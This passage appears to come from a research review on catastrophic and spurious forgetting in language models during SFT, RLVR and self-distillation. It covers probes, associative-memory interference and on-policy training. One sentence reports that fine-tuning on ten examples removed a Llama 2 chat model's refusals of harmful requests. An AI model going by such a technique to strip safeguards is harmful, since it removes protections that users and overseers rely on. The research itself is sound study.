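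Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher when measured with the probe than with the best score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts. At least one of the 1,000 answers was right for 44% of the questions, but the probe's top-ranked answer was right for only 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe did not rank first may have been lucky guesses.

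A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't stored the fact. It might learn that certain names sound like plausible authors, or detect that the model is unsure about a wrong answer even though the model doesn't hold the right one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on other questions and requiring it to rank all the answers to a single question. Even so, a successful probe shows only that a classifier can read the information, and the model may be unable to use it.

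A probe's failure is ambiguous too, because training can change the form of the information so that an old probe can't read it. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) shows this in a small Llama model that learned to classify relations between people and organisations. Disrupting the model's memory mechanism just as it moved on to a new task cut its success on earlier classes by 80 to 82 points. A probe fitted to an undisturbed run couldn't tell those classes apart in the disrupted model, but a newly fitted probe separated them nearly as well as in the undisturbed run. However, a new probe trained on the missing items can learn them itself, so a probe for single facts has to be trained on other facts.

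### Bringing facts back with brief retraining

If a model relearns old facts much faster than new ones, or recovers facts that the retraining didn't include, it can't have lost them completely. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including birthday, university and employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

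To see what the model still knew, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies of it on questions about half of the original data and tested them on the other half. The retraining couldn't teach the tested answers, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100% in copies saved during the first 150 steps of training, and to 96% in the copy saved at the end. So the model still held almost all the facts it had stopped giving. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task at hand.

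This result is convincing because the retraining items were separate from the test items. The same study found that training on ten examples removed a Llama 2 chat model's refusals of harmful requests, and that training on ten examples of refusal restored them. This is weaker evidence that the lost behavior was still in the model, because refusing is a single habit that ten examples might teach from scratch.

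Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can stop giving so many facts at once without losing them. Suppose that for an old question, the model scores the correct answer at 8 and the answers to some new questions at 5. Training on the new questions raises the scores of all the new answers by 4, whatever the question. The new answers now score 9, so the model gives one of them instead, but the correct answer still ranks first among the old answers. Subtracting 4 from the new answers' scores would make the model give the correct answer again.

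To test this in a small model, Palit and colleagues split the change in an old fact's scores into two parts:

change in scores = average change across old facts of the same kind + change specific to this fact

When Palit and colleagues removed the average part, the sudden collapse disappeared and the model recalled the old facts almost perfectly. The changes specific to each fact still caused a slow decline, which they regard as the lasting kind of forgetting. On this view, a model loses access to facts suddenly, while deletion happens slowly.

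They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, after training it on new facts. They removed the strongest direction, which should carry most of the shared shift, from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped giving, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The model also lost some of the new facts. But the edit did more than undo the training, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had at the same accuracy on new facts.

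In one version of the experiment, the model recovered many old facts by itself as training on the new ones continued. The new facts were about invented people with random attributes, so the model eventually had to learn each one separately, and the shared shift stopped helping. When the new facts were about real products, whose type is a clue to the manufacturer, the model did not recover the old facts until the edit. A score taken at one point in training can therefore overstate or understate how much the model has lost.

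These are the best demonstrations that a model can stop giving facts it still holds, but they come from small models trained on new facts. Mathematics training also favours a narrow range of answers, mostly numbers and formulas, so it might cause a similar shared shift, though Palit and colleagues didn't test that.

### The experiment that would decide it

None of these studies ran all the tests on facts that a model had lost during training on mathematics. An experiment could do so using the invented biographies. Researchers would add statements about thousands of fictitious people to a model's pretraining text and leave out a second group. They would then train one copy of the model with RLVR on mathematics and code alone, and another with SFT on reasoning traces from the same problems. A third copy would get no further training and would take every test twice, to show how many answers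 change by chance.

Before and after training, each copy would answer questions about the people without a reasoning trace, with a few worked examples to set the format. A fact would count as lost if the model gave it in at least 90 of 100 samples before training and in fewer than 10 afterwards. The researchers would try to recover the lost facts by using the original sentences, using new probes, and removing the strongest direction of the weight update. Finally, they would retrain the model on half of the lost facts and test it on the other half.

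The people left out of pretraining show how often each method succeeds by luck. If a method recovers a share h of the lost facts and gets a share g of the never-learned ones right, the share of lost facts that the model still holds is roughly

(h − g)/(1 − g)

If the model recovers 70% of the lost facts and guesses 10% of the never-learned ones, the recovery rate corrected for guessing is 67%. If it did no better on the lost facts than on the never-learned ones in any test, deletion would be the best explanation. Every method could still miss a remaining trace, so the researchers should also check whether the model relearns lost facts faster than it learns new ones.

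Asking about the people left out of the training data would also test the third view, that the model has kept its facts but become readier to guess. If so, it would lose few of the biographies it had learned, but it would start inventing birthdays for the left-out people, where it used to answer "I don't know".

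## How learning new facts disturbs old ones

New facts in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be one reason a model loses old facts, whether those are deleted or only become inaccessible. For example, a model that learns that an unfamiliar town is in Greece may start saying that towns it used to locate correctly are in Greece too.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, demonstrated the effect in PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first sorted short questions from EntityQuestions by how reliably the model could answer them. To measure this, they put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt, along with 16 randomly sampled answers.

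| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

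They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown to the model, learning all the unknown ones should lower its score by 4.15 points. The measured drop was 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. Stopping after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data) avoided most of the drop, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

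Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. Their main evidence was that the harm spread to kinds of question absent from training, such as who founded a company. On those questions, the harm estimated by the equation was 3.0 instead of 8.3.

### Separating new facts from a new format

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues returned to the question in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted facts in the same way, using 20 prompts per question, but kept only those the model always or never got right. They divided these into three sets.

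| Set | Contents | Used in training? | What accuracy on it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 8,000 highly known facts | Yes | Whether the model has learned the question format |
| Unknown | 8,000 unknown facts | Yes | Whether it has learned the new facts |
| Held-out | Other highly known facts | No | Whether it has kept its old facts |

The questions were about facts such as a country's capital or the language of a book. Knowing one country's capital doesn't help a model work out another's, so training was unlikely to teach it the held-out answers.

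Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format within two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. In a second run without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

The second run matters because a change in answer format can look like forgetting. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, medical SFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%. But in a sample of 300 questions that the model got wrong only after training, 77% of the answers were too wordy or in the wrong form, and a prompt with four worked examples restored correct answers to 90% of the questions. Both of Kaplan and colleagues' runs taught the same short-answer format, so format can't explain the gap between them.

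The models more readily lost facts they knew less well. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on known facts alone cut accuracy on weakly known facts from roughly 16% to between 4% and 5%, while training that included unknown facts left it at about 14%. Leaving out new facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but not everything it can sometimes recall. If a model gets worse at obscure questions after reasoning training, new facts may not be the cause.

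### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss of well-known facts. If SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, training on any unknown facts should do similar harm. If the model is running out of capacity to store facts, the harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how similar the new facts are to the old.

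To separate these explanations, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to say which country each of a set of invented places was in. Half the experiments used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The answers were real countries, each used about equally often, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

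Accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million lookalike place names. With random identifiers, it fell 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Forgetting changed little when the researchers replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels, staying between 38 and 41 points for lookalike place names and at about 4 points for identifiers.

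They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a lookalike with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

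| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Points of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Lookalike with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Lookalike with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Lookalike | 0.71 | 10.3 |

These results are strong evidence against a simple shortage of capacity, because a model with only 1.5 billion weights stored a million arbitrary facts with almost no loss. They are weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess when a name looks like a town but not when it sees a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee", and forgetting would then also increase with resemblance. The test used only one kind of question, so it does not explain why the harm in the 2024 experiment spread to other kinds.

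*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found similar leakage with ordinary text. After a model learned a new fact from one of 1,320 varied passages, it sometimes used that fact in unrelated contexts. The probability the model gave the passage's key word before training predicted the size of this effect.

### Why similar facts collide

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with an associative memory, a simplified model of how a network stores facts. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key kₓ, the vector that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is one matrix that adds up all the stored facts:

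W = Σₓ u_a(x) kₓᵀ

where a(x) is the right answer for subject x. Each term is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every number in the answer vector by every number in the key. To answer a question about x, the model gives each possible answer the score

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

and picks the highest. If all keys were perpendicular and had length 1, each would retrieve only its own answer. In practice, keys overlap, so each subject also retrieves a little of what the model has stored about others.

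Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with key k_new and answer a. It turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_y = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s), and training reduces the loss −log p_a. The slope of this loss is p_a − 1 with respect to the right answer's score and p_y with respect to the score of any other answer. Because each score depends on W through u_y and k_new, one training step with learning rate η changes the memory by

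ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_newᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This update is a single outer product, or a rank-one matrix, just like a stored fact. It changes the scores for an old subject by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_old = η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_newᵀ k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the old fact doesn't change. If it is close to 1, the old subject gets nearly the same push towards the new answer as the new subject.

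A two-dimensional example shows this. Let Italy be (1, 0) and Greece (0, 1), and let Milan's key be (1, 0). If the memory holds only the fact that Milan is in Italy, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan's is 0.8. Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

The model now takes one step with η = 1 to learn that Bergadena is in Greece. The term u_a − ū is (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69). Bergadena's scores become 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece, so the model has learned the new fact. Milan's scores move by 0.8 times as much, to 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the model now places Milan in Greece too.

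Another identifier has the key (0.1, 0.995), which overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1. After the same step, this identifier scores −0.42 for Italy and 0.52 for Greece, so the model learns this fact too. But Milan scores 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece, so its answer doesn't change.

For many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old one rises as this ratio falls:

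m / (η √(S/d))

Here m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before training, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and each new key. The formula fits the greater loss of maybe-known facts, which presumably have smaller leads.

### Where the explanation is incomplete

This formula doesn't match the results if the similarities in the table are taken as the overlaps. S would be about 5,000 for 10,000 lookalikes with an average similarity of 0.71, and at least 200,000 for a million identifiers with an average of 0.45. The identifiers should therefore cause much more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the lookalikes. Kaplan and colleagues say the account predicts only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much, but here it gets the order wrong.

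One possible reason is that the similarity scores include something common to every name. Palit and colleagues built this into their own associative memory by giving every key a shared part and an individual part:

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact and α sets the balance. Two such keys overlap by about α even if the subjects have nothing else in common. What happens next depends on the answers. If all the new answers come from the same region of the vocabulary, the pushes through the shared part add up. If they are spread evenly, most of the pushes cancel.

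Palit and colleagues saw this difference in a small model trained on invented biographies. When the new answers came from only one half of the possible answers, recall of old facts whose answers were in the other half collapsed suddenly. Recall of old facts declined slowly when the new answers came from both halves.

The countries in the place-name experiment were spread evenly, so the shared part of the keys may have done little harm, and which facts were forgotten may have depended on how closely individual names resembled each other. But this doesn't explain why identifiers paired with random labels also caused only 4 points of forgetting, since no old fact used those labels as its answer. Recall might have collapsed suddenly and recovered by the time the model had learned the new facts, as happened in some of Palit and colleagues' experiments.

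The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training and that each new fact has a different answer. Neither was true in the experiments. The representations of held-out places drifted by about 11% when the model learned 10,000 lookalikes, compared with 5% when it learned identifiers. This supports the idea that similar facts interfere, but it also means that training changed both the old keys and the memory they look up.

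### Learning new facts while holding on to old answers

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which trains a model while holding its outputs close to those of an earlier copy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continued training the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts with the loss

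L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The second term is

L_distill = τ² · average over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ))

where z stands for each model's scores for the next token. The weight λ was 1 and the temperature τ was 0.5. At this temperature, a probability split of 90% to 10% becomes about 99% to 1%, so the penalty concentrates on the answers the teacher considers most likely.

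It may seem odd that this works, because the teacher doesn't know the new facts and the penalty pulls the student towards the teacher's wrong answers. The arithmetic is easiest to see at a temperature of 1. For a new fact with answer a, the two terms together are smallest when

p_y = ½ (1 if y = a, otherwise 0) + ½ q_y

where q_y is the teacher's probability for answer y. The new answer gets at least half the probability, enough to make it the student's first choice, and the other answers keep their relative order. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the new answer towards 100%, and each extra push can disturb similar facts.

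With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak. The student still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. In the experiment with 10,000 lookalike names, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked just as well, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. Penalties on weight changes, including elastic weight consolidation, protected old facts much less.

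The method also worked on ordinary instruction data, though the effect was smaller and less certain. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They tested it on 229 facts it had already known well.

| Training | Before | After five epochs | Fall from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 82.1% | 79.5% | 7.4 points |
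| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 1.7 points |

The highest score, 86.9%, came from the ordinary SFT run after three epochs. That run then fell 7.4 points, ending only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it started. Most of the fall was therefore the loss of an earlier gain, and stopping after three epochs would have avoided it. Self-distillation did not make the responses noticeably worse. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to the dataset's reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT, a difference within the variation between runs.

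### Do reasoning traces contain new facts?

Kaplan and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights that had no reasoning training, and trained them mostly on short factual answers. Their results apply to reasoning training only if it also teaches new facts. RLVR on mathematics gives a model no outside text from which to learn new facts, but the traces used in distillation may include facts the student model doesn't know.

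Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement in *Stick to What You Know*. They split 3,468 responses written by people for a chat dataset into separate claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, had another model write five questions. They then asked Qwen3-4B-Base each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. By this standard, Qwen3-4B-Base already knew 79.4% of the claims, so about a fifth were new to it.

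Becker and colleagues then removed the unknown claims and trained the model on the rewritten responses. When it wrote biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The rewritten data could include refusals in place of responses that had too little left, so the training may have taught the model to refuse directly. The result shows that training on unknown claims affects how readily a model makes things up, but it doesn't show whether such training erases facts the model knew.

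A fifth is only a rough guide for traces, which people didn't write and which cover different subjects. Traces about factual questions contain many claims. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that they can pass on supporting facts as well as answers when a question takes several steps. But Atmakuru and Goyal found that between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their models' traces contained a false statement, depending on the model and dataset. A student that imitates such traces could learn new falsehoods along with new facts.

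Reasoning traces about mathematics seem to contain less factual knowledge. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did consistently worse on medical questions, and attributed this to gaps in its medical knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning raised the study's measure of knowledge on medical tasks by 6.2% on average, so training examples can help a model supply relevant facts, whether by teaching them or by making them easier to recall.

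Other evidence suggests that reasoning traces mainly teach a model to recall facts it already has. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on such traces. The Qwen model's score on a collection of science benchmarks rose from 37.1 to 42.0 after training on mathematics traces, but only to 40.5 after training on science and engineering traces. The science traces should have helped more if the main benefit were new scientific facts, although many of the test questions also involve mathematics.

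Li and colleagues also extracted facts from the fine-tuned models' traces and gave them to the original models. This improved the original models' answers even when they had already learned those facts. Fine-tuning had therefore made the models better at choosing which facts to bring up.

Distillation could also cause errors on old questions without teaching any new facts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models had usually answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. For questions that required factual knowledge, it attributed the errors to overconfidence that the students had copied from teachers trained with RLVR. This overconfidence is closer to the habit Gekhman and colleagues suspected in 2024 than to interference between similar facts.

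Becker and colleagues' method could help tell these explanations apart, since it would work on traces as well as on responses written by people. Researchers could find which claims in a set of traces a student doesn't know, then train one copy of the student on the full traces and another on traces without those claims. If only the first copy lost old facts, the new claims would be the likely cause. If both lost them equally, the cause would have to be something else in the traces or in how the student learned from them.

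## Why training on the model's own outputs causes less forgetting

A model can forget because of how it learns, even when its training examples contain no new facts. A model that imitates another's reasoning traces has to adopt the other model's wording and methods, even on questions it could already answer. In reinforcement learning, a model instead trains on text it has just written, called on-policy data. Some researchers argue that this keeps its outputs close to what they were before training, so it forgets little and needs little extra protection.

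### Similar gains, different losses

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, comparing SFT with GRPO without a KL penalty on each task. The SFT examples for mathematics were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured forgetting on six tests unrelated to the training tasks, which covered common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming.

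With GRPO, scores on the old tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. When SFT improved the new skill by a similar amount, scores on the old tests fell sharply, most of all after training on mathematics. On the chemistry task, this trade-off under SFT was no better in a model with 14 billion weights than in one with 3 billion.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge questions from MMLU, or an arithmetic puzzle. The SFT examples were correct responses from a larger Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

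| Model | Training | Instructions | Knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
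| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. So neither the group comparison nor the penalty can be the main protection against forgetting.

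GRPO also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of this on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that trained only on correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from other models behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from whether the model was trained on its own outputs, not from whether it learned from wrong answers.

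### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a small network. They trained it to respond to a handwritten even digit with any even digit, and to an odd digit with any odd digit. Both 4 and 8 were correct for a picture of a 2, for example, so there were many ways to get every answer right. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost.

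The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new), the divergence between the original and trained networks' answers on the new task. A single curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The reverse divergence, KL(new‖base), explained 93%. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight changes doesn't account for hallucination. In the language models, KL(base‖new) explained 71%.

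If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should also cause little forgetting when its examples are close to what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues could test this in the digit task because they could calculate, for each picture, the fully correct set of label probabilities closest to the original network's. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning has no special protective effect of its own, at least in a small network. Chen and colleagues found something similar in language models, where SFT on text from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

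A small example shows how far apart equally correct models can be. Suppose a base model has two correct ways to answer a question and uses them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The other half of its answers are wrong. Training could make it fully correct in any of these ways:

| New probabilities | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 |
| 1 and 0 | ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 |
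| 0 and 1 | ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 |

Throwing away the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other fully correct model is closer to the base. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. SFT trains the model to match its examples, so if the teacher always writes the rarer answer, the student ends up at a distance of 2.30 from the base.

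Real training may not preserve the proportions exactly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simplified model of reasoning, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty concentrates on the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example, the probabilities of the two correct answers would move to 1 and 0, a distance of 0.92. This is still much less than 2.30, but the model no longer gives one of its original correct answers.

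The proof also concerns KL(new‖base), while the best predictor was KL(base‖new). KL(base‖new) is infinite if the new model gives zero probability to anything the base model might say, and all three models in the table give zero probability to the wrong answers. A larger gap is that neither divergence is measured on the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a change in a model's answers about chemistry should predict what it forgets elsewhere.

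### Why correct examples can do harm

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence each method reduces. SFT reduces KL(target‖model), which is large when the model gives little probability to something in the examples, so the model has to spread its probability across all of them. Reinforcement learning reduces KL(model‖target), which is large when the model produces something the target wouldn't, so the model can settle on one good kind of answer. This is called mode-seeking.

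Mode-seeking can make forgetting worse, because a model may abandon its old behaviour for the new. This happened when Chen and colleagues simulated all of a model's behaviour as a single bell curve. By the time the curve mostly covered the new task, its overlap with the old behaviour had fallen by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT. They then used two curves, one for old knowledge and one closer to the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the closer curve and left the old one largely alone, while SFT took probability away from the old one and reduced the overlap by 0.12. Two curves are probably the better picture, because language models have many separate behaviours. But reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from both curves.

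Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into proofs. Suppose old and new answers don't overlap at all, and the model gives a total probability β to the old ones. Training only on new examples then adds this term to the SFT loss:

ln(1/(1 − β))

The term is 0.69 when β is 0.5 and zero only when β is zero. SFT on new examples alone therefore pushes the model to drop its old answers completely, even if it could keep them. In this analysis, reinforcement learning keeps the old answers, but its target includes them from the start, as it would with a KL penalty. The proof therefore can't explain why GRPO forgets so little without a KL penalty.

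Even a teacher's choice of words can cause errors. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple classifier that copying such a preference can lead to wrong answers on an earlier task, even if every training example is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it rewards all correct wordings equally. The proof assumes that the classifier starts with no preference of its own, which isn't true of language models.

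Generating new text at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested how recent the text has to be. They first used SFT to train the model on correct responses it had written before training began. This didn't prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests after training on its own MMLU responses, more than the 28.9 points it lost after training on the larger model's responses.

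That result is a problem for the distance account, because training a model on its own answers with the wrong ones removed should have led it to the nearest solution, like the split of 0.8 and 0.2. But Chen and colleagues saved at most five responses per question and trained on them twice, so the model may have learned those particular texts instead of the range of answers they came from. Its outputs did move far from the base model, with a divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO.

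Generating a new set of responses at the start of each pass worked much better. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

### Learning from examples without copying them

Reinforcement learning can't teach a model about an earthquake that happened after its pretraining if the model never produces the right answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a model to learn from outside examples while still training on its own text.

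The method uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only a question and generates a response. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also receives an example answer. At each token of the student's response, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike the teacher in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, this teacher also supplies the new information.

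On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them when it saw an example answer. Its outputs with the example diverged from the base model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. After training on each of three skills, the self-distilled model had no significant loss of earlier abilities, while SFT caused substantial forgetting.

The method also taught the model new facts. The researchers wrote questions about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never read about. It answered 89% of them fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. However, the tests of forgetting used the three skills, so these results don't show whether learning about new disasters harmed recall of old ones.

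Self-distillation can also preserve a model's tendency to reason at length. Olmo-3-7B-Think writes long reasoning traces, but the medical examples used to train it further contained none. SFT on these examples cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the response length.

The method did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to make good use of the examples it saw. It also took about four times as long as SFT, and the researchers had difficulty using it to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does. That makes it a poor substitute for the first stage of reasoning training, where a developer wants a large change in how the model writes.

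In theory, self-distillation should use KL(student‖teacher), but Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with KL(teacher‖student), the direction SFT uses. This counts against the mode-seeking explanation. The source of the text may matter more than the direction of the divergence.

### When distance doesn't predict forgetting

Two later studies support the link between distance and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved a small Qwen mathematics model further from its base than GRPO did and caused more forgetting. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) taught models new facts with a memory-saving form of LoRA, and the versions that drifted furthest tended to forget most.

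Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(base‖new) and forgetting across their models, tasks and methods. Some of the weakness comes from mixing tasks, since divergences on the arithmetic puzzle were often more than ten times as large as on the others. But divergence was an unreliable predictor within each task too. They compared SFT on a model's own saved responses with SFT on the larger model's responses, using two models and three tasks. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and forgot least, so divergence separated it from SFT but didn't reliably rank the two kinds of SFT.

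*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) compared three models that had drifted almost equally far from the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, but had forgotten very different amounts. An aggressive SFT run on school mathematics lowered the model's scores on two other tests by an average of 6.4 points. A student trained on its own text, with this damaged model as its teacher, lost 1.6 points, and a model trained with reinforcement learning lost 0.2. Nie measured drift by comparing the words in the models' outputs, which is much cruder than measuring KL divergence. SFT doesn't always cause forgetting, since a gentler run improved mathematics with no forgetting on average.

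Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after chemistry training. They searched for the model's circuit, the set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) it uses to answer the questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model kept 52%. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that the size of this shift in outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

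This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it seems. The circuit study started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so it compares SFT with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured divergence on the old tests, while the rule in *RL's Razor* concerns divergence on the new task. Some overlap between circuits is also expected by chance, because each contains about half the heads. Random circuits of the same sizes would keep about 51% and 46% of the original heads, so the SFT model's 52% is barely above chance.

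### Does the protection cover facts?

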